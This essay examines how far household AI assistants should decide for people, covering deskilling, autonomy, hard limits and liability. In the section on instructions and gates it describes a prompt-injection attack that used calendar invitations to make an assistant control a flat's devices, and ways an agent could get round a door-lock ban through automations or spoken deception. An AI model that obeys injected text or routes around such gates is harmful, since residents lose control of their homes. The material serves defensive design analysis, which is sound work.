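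Android Central's *Does a digital personal assistant have ethical responsibilities?* recounts an argument between the columnist, Jerry Hildenbrand, and a friend who lived alone. She wished that her new speaker could recognise a dangerous situation, such as a home invasion or an abusive partner, and call for help. Hildenbrand did not want a device to make that decision for him, even if it would usually be right, but he admitted that he would mind less when she asked about his wife and daughters. His hesitation is understandable, but his wife and daughters might prefer to decide for themselves.

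The woman with the violent partner might not want the system to call the police either. If officers respond to an uncertain alarm and find nothing they can act on, they leave her alone with a man who now knows that something in the house reported him. She may have been planning to leave on Friday, when he would be away. A live-in migrant worker may fear that a police visit would threaten her job or visa. Some of the workers whom He and colleagues interviewed felt unable to object even to intrusive cameras because they had the same fears. There is a very strong case for helping these women, but less of one for letting the system choose when and how.

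The simplest alternative to calling outsiders straight away is to speak to the person first. Suppose the detector in the invented example asks, "Are you all right?", and raises the alarm only if it gets no reassuring answer. If 95 per cent of people who are fine say so, about 500 of the 9,999 false alarms remain. If 2 per cent of people in real trouble also say they are fine, 97 of the 99 real alarms remain. About one alarm in six is then real, up from one in a hundred. This works well for a suspected fall, since a person lying on the floor has good reason to answer honestly. It fails for violence, because the attacker may be the one who answers.

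If nobody answers, the system can alert a contact whom the person chose in advance. A neighbour with a key can quickly check whether someone is hurt, which the system can't tell from a thud followed by silence, and a needless visit from a neighbour does much less harm than one from the police. But the account holder usually enters the contacts. If a violent partner holds the account, he may have listed himself, and the system would then report his victim's call for help to him. Each adult in the home should therefore be able to choose a contact without the account holder seeing it. That won't protect someone whose partner forces her to show him every setting, so she also needs a way to reach help through a device that he doesn't control.

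A phrase agreed in advance avoids much of the guesswork. If a woman at risk has told the system that "did you order the blue towels?" means "send my sister", it only has to recognise those words, not decide whether a raised voice is a quarrel, a film or an assault. She also chooses when to call for help, which matters if she has arranged to leave on Friday. She can't use the phrase if she is unconscious, and a small child couldn't be expected to use one.

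Some emergencies leave no time for these steps. A person whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes, so a system with strong evidence that this has happened should ask once, briefly, and call an ambulance while the neighbour is on the way. Smoke and rising heat in a bedroom where nobody answers justify calling the fire brigade immediately. These emergencies differ from a loud argument behind a closed door because the evidence is mostly physical, nearly everyone in the house would want the call, and the people who arrive can see whether, for example, anything is burning.

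## What is lost when the system guesses correctly?

Few people would object to a machine calling the fire brigade if their house really was on fire, but for many other decisions, a correct guess doesn't remove every objection. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher examines three arguments that don't depend on the assistant making mistakes: that delegation weakens people's capacities, threatens their autonomy, and takes the meaning out of acts of care between them. He thinks each raises a real concern, but none justifies rejecting AI assistants in general.

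### The birthday present

Suppose a man's assistant knows his sister's birthday is on Thursday. It works out from her messages that she would like a particular teapot, orders it, and has it delivered with a card in his name. She loves it, and he remembers the birthday only when she phones to thank him.

The assistant correctly guessed what she wanted and that he would have wanted to send something. But she is thanking him partly for thinking of her, which he hadn't done.

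Danaher takes this objection from Evan Selinger, who criticised apps that send affectionate messages to a user's partner. Selinger's first complaint was that the messages are deceptive. Danaher answers that white lies can help a relationship, and that an automated message can be sincere. Someone who dictates three loving texts on Monday for the assistant to send during the week may mean every word. The brother can't use this defence, because he didn't choose the teapot or write the card.

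Selinger's second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the other person, and automating them removes that thought. Danaher considers this close to an objection in principle, but he limits it to acts whose main value lies in doing them consciously. A text saying "arrived safely" is just as useful if a phone sends it. When an act is valuable both for its usefulness and for being done consciously, he suggests that people should do it themselves at least some of the time.

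A present has both kinds of value. The teapot works equally well whoever chose it. The assistant could have done most of the work without taking over the part his sister cares about. If it had reminded him on Monday and he had remembered her admiring a teapot in a café, it could still have found the shop, paid and arranged the delivery.

Danaher also points out that people often act without thinking even when no machine is involved. Someone may answer "I love you too" by reflex. If the trouble with an automated message is that nobody was thinking, the reflex seems no better. One response he considers is to object to thoughtlessness in both cases. A brother who sends the same bath salts every year hasn't thought much about his sister either, but she can tell that from the gift. A better guess, like the teapot, is worse in this respect because it gives her a false idea of how well he knows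 her.

### Do unused abilities fade?

The argument about weakened capacities is a reply to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do more without thinking. He argued that mental effort is limited, so people should save it for what matters. In *The Glass Cage* (2014), the writer Nicholas Carr objected that people who hand over their thinking may lose the ability to think, and so have less mental effort available for important things.

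Carr relied partly on an experiment in which people solved a logic puzzle about getting travellers across a river. Those whose software showed which moves the rules allowed were faster at first. But those without the prompts later solved it with fewer wrong moves, and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

Danaher accepts that people get worse at tasks they stop doing, but he doesn't think this is always a loss. When his bank began categorizing his spending and suggesting budgets, he stopped keeping track himself and saved more money. He had never enjoyed the task, and he was unlikely to have to manage without the bank's help. The loss would be more serious if it spread to other abilities, if he valued the activity for its own sake, or if he might suddenly have to do without the help.

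Several recent studies have measured what people can do after using AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles, in which people could ask a simulated AI assistant for help and later had to work alone. People asked more often when requests cost them less, and those who asked did worse when working alone. Their later skill was more closely associated with how much they had kept reasoning independently than with how often they had asked. But people who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to ask, so these associations don't show that asking caused the poorer results.

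Randomised experiments are better evidence of cause. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 novice software engineers, as *Brainrot* (2026) reports. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly more efficient. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found people persisted less and did worse on their own after brief AI assistance in mathematics and reading. Karny and colleagues (2024), however, detected no later drop in skill.

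In a much larger study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, Strömberg and colleagues (2026) estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the students may explain part of the result. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cautions that the experiments on programming, mathematics and reading don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

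The evidence that people who use AI lose established skills is weaker than the evidence that they fail to learn new ones. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons to doubt this result: the study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly.

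These studies are fairly good evidence that AI can weaken learning when it replaces a person's own effort. They provide much less evidence about experienced adults, and none tested household decisions such as whether to keep a relative's letters.

### Practising on small decisions

In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended this worry to *moral deskilling*, the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of practice. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains that Vallor's argument treats virtues much like practical skills. People become good at them by practising in suitable conditions and getting feedback, so a technology that takes away the practice or the feedback can prevent people from developing or keeping the skill.

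A carer has to know what a sick person needs and how to provide it in a way that comforts them, which takes experience with patients. If a robot does all the caring, people get no such experience. Vallor nevertheless supports robots that relieve carers of exhausting tasks and leave them more time for the patient.

In an ordinary home, people practise making value judgements mostly through small decisions. Suppose a boy grows up with a system that decides whose turn it is to wash up, when he should apologise to his brother, and whether his grandmother would like a visit. It decides well every time. Twenty years later, he and his brother have to decide whether their father can still live alone. He can ask the system for an excellent opinion, but he has had little practice at noticing that his father is frightened, or at giving way to his brother.

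Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* compares moral decision-making to flying. Pilots use autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight, but they take off and land themselves so that they don't lose the skills they most need. This suggests that people could automate easy moral decisions and make the difficult ones themselves. But pilots land on every flight, while a family may decide only once whether a parent should move out of their home. If difficult decisions are that rare, people have to get most of their practice from easy ones.

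Moral deskilling is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on it. It is easier to show in an experiment that AI influences a moral judgement than that it weakens the ability to make one. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), for example, compared how far people conformed to the moral judgements of other people, an AI that gave reasons, and an AI that didn't. Conformity to the AI that gave reasons didn't differ significantly from conformity to people, but conformity to the AI without reasons differed from both. The researchers conclude that reasoned justifications can shape people's moral judgements, partly because the AI seems unbiased. An assistant that explains its decisions may therefore persuade its users without giving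 them any practice at deciding.

Assistants could also help people practise. Green suggests that AI could train people's moral attention by pointing out ethical issues. The boy's system could mention that nobody has visited the grandmother for a month and let him decide what to do, instead of sending her a message.

### Choices that someone else has arranged

Danaher divides the threat to autonomy into two parts, one of which is that delegation can weaken the link between what a person chooses and what happens. If he tells his partner that he vacuumed when a robot did it, he is claiming credit for more than he did, which was to buy and use the robot. He thinks this matters little for vacuuming, since people may want to save their effort for other things.

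An assistant can also influence what people choose by deciding which options they see. To judge how serious this is, Danaher uses three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz:

- *The person chooses for reasons they can understand.* Someone who can't follow a recommendation may still have an understandable reason for trusting the assistant that made it. The condition is at risk if they follow its advice automatically.
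- *The person has an adequate range of worthwhile options.* An assistant may help here, because nobody can consider every film or book, and too many options can make choosing harder.
- *Nobody coerces or manipulates the person.* This condition worries him most, because companies design assistants for profit and can use them to steer people.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls one form of this steering hypernudging. Unlike an ordinary nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, a hypernudge keeps changing what a person sees, based on their behaviour, to make them more likely to choose what the designer wants.

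Danaher replies that people's preferences have never been entirely of their own making, and that the Church once had enormous influence over the choices of ordinary Europeans. He says hypernudging differs from other influences in degree and tends to serve preferences the user has already expressed. He adds that people can tell whether a choice has made them happy, and can stop using an assistant if it hasn't. He accepts that some risks need regulation.

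These replies work better for an assistant that recommends things than for one that acts. A person can easily reject five suggestions for dinner, but will probably eat a dinner that is already cooked when they get home. Following a person's earlier preferences is also less reassuring if the system helped to form them.

### How a guess can make itself true

Suppose a household system plans a woman's dinners, orders the ingredients and cooks. She enjoys lasagne on eight evenings out of ten. She would enjoy fish stew on nine out of ten, but the system has never made it. The system assumes she has an even chance of enjoying any dish it hasn't made.

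1. She asks for lasagne several times during a busy month because it is the first thing that comes to mind.
2. The system infers that she likes lasagne and starts making it without being asked.
3. She eats it because it is ready and she likes it well enough.
4. The system counts the meal as further evidence for lasagne. It learns nothing about the stew, because it didn't serve any.
5. Lasagne still has the highest estimate the next evening, so the system makes it again and returns to step 3.

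After 100 lasagnes, of which she has enjoyed about 80, the system's estimate for lasagne is accurate. Its estimate for the stew is still 50 per cent. The system is right that she likes lasagne, but it never finds the dish she would like more.

The system may also become sure that she prefers lasagne to everything else. Suppose it assumes that she would eat the lasagne on 95 per cent of evenings if she preferred it, and on 30 per cent if she didn't. Five lasagnes in a row then multiply the odds that she prefers it by (0.95/0.3)<sup>5</sup>, or about 318. If the odds started even, the probability is now over 99 per cent. But most people eat a dinner that is ready for them, even if they would rather have something else. If she would eat it on 95 per cent of evenings in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the hall light, and the five dinners are no evidence of what she prefers.

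In time, the preference may become real. After a year, the cupboard is full of pasta, and she rarely thinks of fish and has forgotten how to cook it. If the system asks what she wants, she says lasagne and means it. The system's guess is now correct, but only because its earlier guesses changed what she wants.

A similar process could affect more important parts of life. London, Razin and colleagues argue in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* that an assistant's limitations can change what its users do. For instance, it might follow a professional who speaks slowly and clearly but fail to separate the conversations at a crowded party. Users may then give up activities they value for ones the assistant supports better. A system that suggests phoning the people a woman already phones most could gradually cut her off from an old friend, even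 if she is glad of every call it suggests.

People form habits without AI too, and a woman who is content with lasagne may not mind missing the stew. She has more reason to object if she would have chosen differently when shown the alternatives. The system has to offer her those alternatives to find out, and it has to do so before she is so used to lasagne that anything else seems like too much trouble.

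The system can weaken the loop by recording who chose each meal. A lasagne she asked for is evidence of what she wants, while one the system chose shows mainly that she was willing to eat it. The system can also give evidence less weight as it ages. Even with both changes, it won't learn anything about the stew unless she sometimes eats something other than lasagne.

The system could ask "What do you feel like tonight?" instead of "Lasagne as usual?", or leave one evening a week for her to plan. It could also try new dishes itself. If she enjoyed half of them, ten new dishes would give her five enjoyable dinners instead of the eight she could expect from lasagne. If those ten evenings were enough to discover the stew, eating stew instead of lasagne would make up for the three lost dinners in about thirty evenings. Such trials are reasonable for someone who has no food allergies, but the system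 shouldn't experiment with her medicine or her friendships.

London and colleagues recommend regularly checking which activities older users value most and whether the assistant supports those activities. If it doesn't, the user may need another kind of help. The check should cover what the woman used to do as well as what she does now, because a record of recent calls would no longer include the old friend.

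### What the person owes to others

A system can guess correctly what someone wants and still miss what that person owes to somebody else. London and colleagues say that a person or an AI system lacks *moral discernment* when it fails to register a morally relevant feature of a situation or its importance.

Their example is Ann, a woman in her seventies whose doctor has urged her for several visits to see a dietitian. At the next appointment, the doctor warns her about diabetes, says she may need an eye specialist, and mentions finding alternatives to sweets. Ann answers, "If you think it will help, what do I have to lose?" The doctor understands that she has agreed to see the dietitian, although neither has said the word "dietitian" at this appointment. An assistant that summarises only what was said may record a blood test and the eye specialist but leave out Ann's agreement.

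Suppose Ann's assistant correctly guesses that she would rather stay at home on a rainy Tuesday, and cancels her taxi. It had overheard her tell a recently widowed friend, "Tuesday, then," but didn't recognise this as a promise. Ann would have gone anyway, because her friend was expecting her.

This failure happens before the assistant weighs any values. Han and colleagues gave their models a list of actions, each of which served some value. But nobody gives Ann's assistant a list that includes keeping her promise, so a better estimate of how much she dislikes rain wouldn't help.

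London and colleagues explain why asking is an imperfect solution. As with the visiting grandson, the system doesn't detect that there is anything to ask, and asking about every conversation would return much of the work to Ann. Telling her what it can't recognise doesn't solve the problem either, because she would have to watch for such moments herself while trying to follow the doctor. They conclude that it may be better to leave complex tasks of this kind to the user until assistants become highly reliable.

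They were writing in 2023 about assistants of the near future. A modern language model with access to Ann's earlier appointments might well infer what she had agreed to. It would still have no record of a promise she made by squeezing her friend's hand at the funeral. A daughter might not know about that promise either, but she would probably ask Ann before cancelling a visit to a widow.

### What people gain by handing decisions over

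In most homes, somebody has to remember dentist appointments, school trips and when to buy milk, and delegating some of this can lighten their mental load. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggesting that people who are short of money or time concentrate on the shortage and do worse at other mental tasks. In one study, a low income was associated with a deficit of up to 15 IQ points. An assistant that takes over some of their planning could make it easier for them to deal with the shortage itself. A mother with two jobs may lose a little practice at planning meals but gain an hour with her son.

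Household AI is not guaranteed to relieve people of work. Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf (2025) point out in *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?* that someone has to install, update and manage the devices, and tidy the floor before the robot vacuum can run. Washing machines saved less work than their makers promised because people began to expect cleaner clothes. Household AI can also change how families divide chores, so who benefits depends partly on what they agree.

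For Ann, the gain may be much greater. London and colleagues note that some older people experience help from relatives as a burden, an intrusion or a loss of independence. Reminders and timers are of limited use to someone whose memory is failing, because she has to remember to set them. An assistant that acts first could let Ann keep her appointments without asking her daughter to manage her week. The warning about lost skills has less force here, because without the assistant's help Ann might miss her appointments rather than get better at remembering them.

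Disabled people may gain independence too. A man who can't use his hands already depends on someone else to cook. If a robot makes whatever he asks for, he can eat when he likes instead of waiting for a carer's visit. He would lose some control if the robot also chose the meals. A person can therefore delegate nearly all the work and still make the decisions.

People also delegate moral questions to each other. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* describes doing this deliberately, by relying on people who have a similar outlook and know more about subjects such as diet or fair trade, and occasionally checking their reasoning. It expresses more reluctance to trust machines, because their rare mistakes could be more extreme and harder to predict, and their reasoning harder to check.

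If the machine never made mistakes, that reason for caution would disappear, but a household system would still differ from a partner. A woman who lets her husband choose the restaurant may choose the next one herself, and each learns something about the other. Letting a paid housekeeper plan the meals is a closer comparison, and few people think this damages anyone's character. But a housekeeper, unlike a household system, goes on holiday, and then the family has to decide for itself what to eat.

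### One decision or a thousand

If a sister wants her brother to choose her birthday present himself, she doesn't get that when his assistant chooses it, even if the assistant guesses correctly what she would like. The number of other presents the assistant chooses that year makes no difference. The loss depends on what the decision means to the people involved, as it does with a letter of condolence or an apology.

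That meaning varies from person to person. Danaher thinks individuals should decide partly for themselves which activities are valuable in their own right, and that social norms also matter. A man who hates shopping but spends every spring repairing his sister's roof may show his affection well enough that way. His sister has a say too, because the gift is part of their relationship.

By contrast, the woman loses nothing from one automatic lasagne, because lost skills and self-confirming preferences develop through repetition. *AI as Teammate* (2026) makes this point about medical training, where each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. But the number of delegated decisions can be a misleading measure of the loss. If a decision comes up once a year and the system always makes it, the person gets no practice. And if two people let the system plan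 six dinners a week, the one who looks at the plan and changes it will keep more of the skill than the one who never looks. This would fit the results of the logic-puzzle experiment.

How often the system decides can also affect what is lost. A father who lets it choose one bedtime story loses nothing, and his daughter may get a better story. If it chooses every story for six years, he will get less practice judging what frightens her, and she may never hear the book he loved at her age. Choosing the story himself once a week would take a few minutes and prevent much of that loss.

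## Which decisions should be closed to the system, and who should set the limits?

A father who chooses one bedtime story a week has set a limit on his household system, and he can change it whenever he likes. A manufacturer can also set limits, for example by building a robot that cannot open the front door even if its owner asks it to. Where nobody has set a limit, the system judges each case as it comes.

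### Fixed rules, permissions and judgement

A hard limit prevents confident mistakes. A robot that cannot put anything in the outdoor bin can't throw out a box there by mistake, even if it is 99.99 per cent sure the box contains waste paper or has not thought of the reason someone might want the contents. The limit also holds when people try to persuade the robot to act. But it stops the robot even when acting would be right. An owner who has decided to get rid of her letters must carry them out herself, and if she can't use her hands, she must wait for somebody who can. The same rigidity can be dangerous at the front door. If the system can never unlock it, a neighbour without a key can't get in to help an owner who is lying in the kitchen with a broken hip.

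A standing permission spares the owner repeated questions and stops the system from assuming authority nobody gave it, but it goes wrong when circumstances change. Suppose the owner, thinking of junk mail, says in March that the robot may recycle any paper left on the hall table. In June her daughter leaves a signed college application there, and the robot recycles it, as the permission allows. The daughter never agreed to the arrangement and may not have heard of it.

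A system that judges case by case might notice the application and would let the neighbour in. But its mistakes are harder to predict, and it may make them when nobody is watching.

A fixed rule is better than the system's judgement when the harm it prevents outweighs the inconvenience it causes. To take invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people ask a system to unlock the door, and the owner would welcome 990 of them. If the system recognises 98 per cent of the welcome visitors and refuses 90 per cent of the unwelcome ones, it opens the door for about 970 people who should come in and one who shouldn't. A rule against ever unlocking the door for visitors would keep the system from admitting any of them. That rule is better only if one intrusion is more than 970 times as bad as one welcome visitor having to ring the bell or find a key, which could well be true of a burglary.

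The 90 per cent figure is also optimistic, because it describes strangers who don't try very hard. Once somebody finds a story that works, such as a gas leak that needs urgent attention, he can use it at every house with the same system, unless the system's refusal is fixed.

### What companies have closed off

Google has chosen a hard limit for doors. On 16 September 2026 it opened early access to Home MCP, which lets outside AI agents read and control a Google Home. MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent can access every device and its event history. An agent can summarise camera footage, count the week's loads of laundry or announce through a speaker that it has finished a task. A parent can ask what the children did when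 they got home and receive the clips.

Google says in its developer newsletter that Home MCP enforces rate limits and safety protections, and prohibits agents from taking sensitive actions such as unlocking doors. A less authoritative source, the newsletter *Agents At The Door*, adds that an agent needs separate authorization from a household manager to see data about familiar faces, and that agents could not create automations at launch. GoogleWatchBlog reports that they now can, but with security-relevant actions blocked. Without that block, an agent forbidden to unlock the door directly could write an automation that unlocked it at midnight, even after the agent had disconnected.

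Children have more authority over the door than these agents do. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* reports that parents can add a child under 13 to the home, and the child can then unlock the front door after school. Google bars child accounts from other things, such as managing the library of familiar faces. Parents have reason to trust a ten-year-old with the door, even though a language model might score better on a written test about dangerous callers, because they know the child, and the child lives there and needs to get in. A stranger also can't fool a million children at once with the same sentence, as he might fool a model used in a million homes.

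Home Assistant, an open-source platform for smart homes, leaves more to the resident. Shivam contrasts it with Google's approach because its users choose, item by item, what an AI agent may reach, but that choice applies to one set of tools, called Device control. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes another set that can read everything in the system, including logs and history, and perform any action. The main connection requires an administrator's account, and its read-only setting is off by default. It also offers every set of tools by default, so a resident who accepts the defaults lets an agent use any tools that future additions to the software bring. Someone who enjoys configuring software can set much narrower limits than Google allows, but the rest of the household depends on that person having done so.

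Amazon mostly uses permissions with a check attached. Users can turn off voice purchasing or require a four-digit code for it. The need for such a check became widely known in January 2017, when a six-year-old in Texas ordered a dollhouse through Alexa. When a television presenter repeated the story on air, some viewers complained that their own devices had tried to order one too. A code stops a child or a television from buying things, but it doesn't show that the assistant has identified the dollhouse the owner wants. Hunches also needs the user's permission before it acts alone.

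### Instructions the model reads and gates it cannot pass

A company can forbid an action by adding a rule such as "never unlock the door" to the model's instructions. The model usually follows it. Alternatively, the company can put a separate program between the model and the lock to reject the command. Google's description of Home MCP fits the second design, because an outside agent has to send its commands through Google's server.

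The difference matters because models don't always follow instructions, as Han and colleagues found when they told models which value to put first. A direct ban on one action is much easier to follow than a priority between values, so suppose a model follows it 99.9 per cent of the time. If something happens once a week that could lead the model to unlock the door, it has about a 5 per cent chance (1 − 0.999<sup>52</sup>) of doing so at least once in a year. A million homes would have about 52,000 wrongly opened doors a year.

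Attackers can also write their own instructions. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, hid commands in calendar invitations sent to a user of Google's Gemini. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the hidden text, and the researchers could then make it open the shutters and switch on the boiler in a real flat. Google added defences in response. But a model has to read untrusted text to be useful, so nobody can promise that such text will never influence it, whereas a gate outside the model doesn't read the text at all.

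Gates block particular actions, but a determined attacker may get the same result another way. An agent that cannot unlock the door may still be able to speak through the kitchen speaker, and a child who hears "Grandma is outside, please let her in" may open the door. Under the ban, the agent can also still read the home's history, which could show a burglar when the house is usually empty. Google acknowledges that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour", as Constantin reports. According to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*, Google's product manager advises users to read the developer policies and terms of service before they connect one. Few families will do that, and such rules only tell developers what they must do, without physically stopping an agent.

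A gate can also enforce only what a simple program can check, such as which device a command would operate, how much an order would cost, or whether a person has pressed a button. It cannot enforce "Never discard anything of sentimental value", because somebody has to judge what has sentimental value. A manufacturer who wants to protect the letters would do better to give the robot no way of opening the outdoor bin. Then, even if the robot misjudged a roomful of keepsakes, the owner would still find them in a crate by the back door.

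### Five reasons to close a decision

*The action cannot be undone.* This reason applies when a mistake would destroy something the owner can't replace, which is why the robot may move the letters but not recycle them. Boiling an egg can't be undone either, but eggs are easy to replace and nobody wants to approve each one. The reason also has to cover acts that only look reversible. A system that unlocks a door can lock it again within a second, but a violent former partner may already be inside. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a system waits for permission to call an ambulance. Delaying an irreversible action often works better than prohibiting it. If the robot keeps everything it clears for thirty days, the owner can reverse most of its wrong decisions, though the stored items will take up some space in the garage.

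*It affects someone who did not consent.* The sister never agreed that a robot could dispose of letters she wants. Her lack of consent is a convincing reason to close the decision only if she has a claim that the owner can't give away, such as owning the letters or having said something in confidence. The owner's standing permission doesn't cover decisions where someone else has such a claim. A system that needed consent from everyone it affected could hardly run a home, since a baby never agreed to the noise of the washing machine and an unconscious guest can't agree to an ambulance.

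When the evidence can't settle a question, that uncertainty supports a hard limit only if mistakes are serious and the system can't be trusted to notice that it is uncertain. The robot that classed the letters as waste paper was in that position, because it made a serious mistake without registering any doubt. But a system that can't tell which of two radio stations a man would like this morning should just play one, because it needs little confidence to make such a minor choice.

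*It commits money or legal standing.* Most people would happily let a system reorder milk, and a heating system spends far more over a winter without placing an order. A price ceiling deals with most spending decisions. Legal standing is harder to cap, because a single sentence can cost the owner more than a year of groceries. An assistant chatting with an insurer might admit that its owner left the tap running, or accept a settlement she would have refused. But renewing a library book also changes someone's legal position, so the system should be barred only from commitments that the owner would expect to read before agreeing to them.

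*The choice expresses who the person is.* A brother's birthday present and a letter of condolence seem to belong here, but no manufacturer can list such choices for everyone. If a man has lost much of his speech after a stroke and relies on an assistant to turn a few words into a letter to his daughter, a rule against automated personal letters would stop him from saying what he most wants to say. One person spends an hour choosing clothes, while another wears whatever is on top of the pile. People therefore have to reserve these choices for themselves, and they should be able to do so without explaining why.

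### Six decisions

These reasons lead to different rules for different decisions, and to different people who ought to set them.

| Decision | Ground for a limit | Rule | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim a lamp | None in most cases | The system judges, and anyone in the room can reverse it | People in the room |
| Reorder milk | Commits a little money | Standing permission with a ceiling on price and quantity | Whoever pays |
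| Discard the letters | Cannot be undone; may affect the sister; evidence is inconclusive | Hard limit on disposal by the system; it may set them aside | Manufacturer |
| Unlock a door | An intrusion cannot be undone and affects everyone inside | Hard limit on opening it by the system's own judgement; a person may open it with a code or key | Manufacturer, with emergency exceptions that residents agree |
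| Refuse a guest's request | The guest did not agree to the house rules | The system may apply a rule the host has stated, and must say whose rule it is | Host, within limits from the manufacturer |
| Call an ambulance | Both a missed call and a long delay may be impossible to undo | No ban; act on strong physical evidence after a brief check | Each adult for themselves, with a default from the manufacturer |

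The system may adjust the lamp only because so little depends on it. If a woman needs the hall light to get downstairs safely, dimming it belongs with more serious decisions, and she should be able to lock it at full brightness.

Refusing a guest's request can be a value judgement even though the system takes no action. Suppose a guest asks for a warmer bedroom and the host has set a maximum of 17 degrees. The system can decline and tell her that the host set the limit, so she can take it up with him. If the host has said nothing, a system that refuses is choosing on its own initiative to put his heating bill above her comfort. It should turn the heating up and let him object. Hosts should not be able to block certain requests, such as those for light on the stairs, a way out of the house or a call for help. The manufacturer has to build in these protections because the guest has no account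 in which to change a setting.

An emergency exception for the door is harder to design than it looks in the table. A fall detector that unlocks the door for a neighbour would also unlock it for anyone outside who learned to imitate a fall. The system could instead send one named neighbour the code to a key safe, so that the door doesn't open for whoever is standing there. If that neighbour were away, the fire brigade would have to break the door.

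Letting residents set every limit would favour whoever holds the account, while companies would set limits that suit their own interests. Google loses little from a ban on unlocking doors, and the ban protects it from blame. A company that earns money from groceries has much less reason to keep orders small. Guests, carers and children are not the customer, so the limits that protect them need to come from outside rules. Residents are better placed to set limits on their own money, routines and relationships.

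The system should not widen any of these permissions itself. After an owner has approved five orders of milk, it may reasonably predict that she would approve a larger grocery order, but it should still ask. Otherwise, her routine approvals would gradually give it authority she never agreed to. Moor wanted people to keep the choice of basic values, and in a home they can lose that choice through settings that nobody remembers changing.

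### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a way to describe how much a system does alone. They define five levels by the role left to the person. Applied to the storage room, the levels look like this:

| Level | Person's role | In the storage room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner points to each item and tells the robot where to put it |
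| 2 | Collaborator | The owner and the robot sort together, and either can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The robot leads and asks the owner what she would like |
| 4 | Approver | The robot works alone and stops only for risky or difficult items |
| 5 | Observer | The robot does everything; the owner can watch and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do, much as Moor separated authority from ability. They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

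A single level fits a household robot poorly. The owner may want to be an observer for the paint tins, an approver for the furniture and an operator for the letters. A certificate would be more useful if it set a level for each kind of action. The scheme also mainly covers the agent and its user, but homes contain several people. When a robot asks the owner to approve moving a nanny's belongings, the owner is an approver and the nanny is at best an observer who can't switch the robot off.

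Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much the model controls the program around it. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses among tools that people have written, and then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over control, because errors can spread through more steps and reach more systems before anyone intervenes. They recommend stopping short of the top level and ensuring that people can still exercise control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the mistake by comparing the warning with other sources.

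One reply is that human control can also harm people. Moor imagined cars that crash less often when passengers cannot take over, and if a woman has collapsed, a system that waits for her approval does not help her. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that they oppose complete autonomy, not every automatic action, so they could accept an ambulance call that she authorized in advance.

A stronger reply is that the scale measures how freely a system plans its actions, while for a household the actions it can reach seem a better guide to risk. An agent that writes code all day but can reach only a shopping list is less dangerous in a home than a crude detector wired to the gas supply. Google's testers had agents build their own dashboards for the home, which is close to the top of the scale, yet the same agents can't get past the block on doors. The scale still matters, because an agent that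 can write new code has more ways to find a route that the designer of a gate overlooked.

An owner can also be in control in name only. If the robot asks her to approve 200 items, she will probably stop reading after the first thirty, and her approval of the letters will mean very little. This is a reason to leave people in charge of fewer decisions and to show them enough about each one to make an informed choice.

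### Who pays for a lost box of letters

Robots can't pay compensation, so someone else must be liable for their wrong guesses. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The revised directive treats software as a product, so the developer of a household AI can be liable as well as the company that made the robot's arms.

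The owner still has to show that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a wrong guess is not automatically a defect. If the robot was supposed never to put anything in the outdoor bin and did, the owner can point to an obvious malfunction, from which a court will presume a defect. If its maker promised only sensible judgement, she may have to argue about what that required. The directive helps her by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Even so, a clear limit makes responsibility easier to establish than a general promise to be careful.

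Even if she won, she would recover little. The directive covers damage to private property and the loss of private data, which would include family photographs. But the letters have almost no market value, and national law decides whether she can recover anything for distress. The directive doesn't apply when an assistant reveals a secret to her sister or buys the wrong insurance, unless it also causes damage that the directive covers. Other laws, such as data protection and contract law, may help in those cases.

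Several companies may be involved if an outside agent sends a bad command through Google's server to another firm's oven. When more than one is liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a resident who builds a system from such software may have nobody to claim against if the software is faulty.

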